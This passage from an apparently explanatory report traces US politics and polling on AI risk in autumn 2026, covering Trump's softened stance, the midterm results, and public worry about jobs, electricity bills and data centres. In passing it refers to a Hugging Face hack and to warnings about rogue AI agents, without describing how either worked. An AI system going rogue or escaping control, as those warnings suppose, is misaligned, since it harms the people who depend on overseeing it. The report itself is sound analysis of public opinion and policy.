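Trump, who had called the danger a hoax in mid-September, also shifted his position. On 4 October he set up a task force on AI, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A month later Reuters quoted him, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This was a noticeable change in tone but not a change in law, and he continued to oppose strict regulation.

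In the midterm elections that November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on, and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety did well, and Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, if Trump will sign it.

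The two readings of the autumn, "nothing happened" and "politics moved", can both be true because they concern different people. The evidence on marches, petitions and voters' priorities is thin, but it mostly supports the view that nothing happened among the public. Politics could still move because a few hundred powerful people read the same posts as everyone else and could act on them the next morning. They may also have acted because they expected voters to care later, as Democrats and Republicans prepared for an election in which AI was already an issue. If so, polls that showed concern were useful to campaigners even though few of the people polled did more than answer.

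But no law has passed yet. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 mainly for reasons unrelated to AI, so if the change of majority makes AI legislation more likely, that is not an effect of the warnings.

### Jobs, electricity and a real hack

Several other things were pushing opinion in the same direction, and most started earlier. Fear of job losses is the clearest example. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, which only returned it to its 2023 level.

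The AP-NORC poll in October found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the motorway all day and night. This is a vivid story about the future in which Theusch is the victim, and he didn't get it from a campaigner. He would show up in a poll as worried about AI, and might well support a slowdown, even if he had never thought about extinction.

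Disputes over data centres are another separate cause. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early that year that asked people about their greatest concern as AI improves. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job losses with 21%. By October, data centres were prominent in major election campaigns. WilmerHale lists job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots as subjects in the midterms, but not extinction. That fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

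This makes it hard to attribute AI's new place in politics to the September warnings. A candidate who promised to keep a data centre out of the county was responding to voters' electricity bills. The warnings may have given such candidates a more serious-sounding reason to oppose AI companies, but nobody has measured this.

AI progress itself is the most difficult cause to separate, because it was also a cause of the warnings. Coxon and Hubinger spoke out because of what they saw AI becoming able to do. The public was seeing some of it too. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

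| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and millions of people tried it. The open letter came out in the same period, so we can't use this series to separate the effect of the product from that of the warning either. Over the next three years, *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and many alarming interviews came out, but the figure stayed within two points. Those stories may have affected their readers, but they didn't make the country as a whole more wary of AI in daily life.

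The warnings had also followed a real incident, the Hugging Face hack that had horrified Engagious's focus groups. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to warnings about rogue AI agents. Readers who knew about the hack had a reason to believe Coxon that readers in 2023 lacked. For those readers, it makes little sense to divide the new concern between the hack and the warning, because each could have made the other more convincing.

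Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, expect actual events to matter most. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority for voters. If so, stories meant to prevent a catastrophe may not make voters prioritize AI, although the hack suggests that a crisis short of catastrophe could.

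Researchers could still learn more about September 2026 than these polls show. Some surveys were probably under way on 8 September, with some people answering on the 7th and others on the 10th. The day a person answered is close to random, at least after adjusting for the kind of person who replies quickly. Comparing the two groups would come closer to isolating the effect of the warnings, since job fears, electricity bills and AI itself hardly changed in three days. Jacobsen's method could help researchers study behaviour. If some towns had much more local coverage of Coxon's resignation than others, for reasons unrelated to their politics, researchers could check whether people there went on to write more letters to Congress or give more money, and whether they were still doing so a year later.
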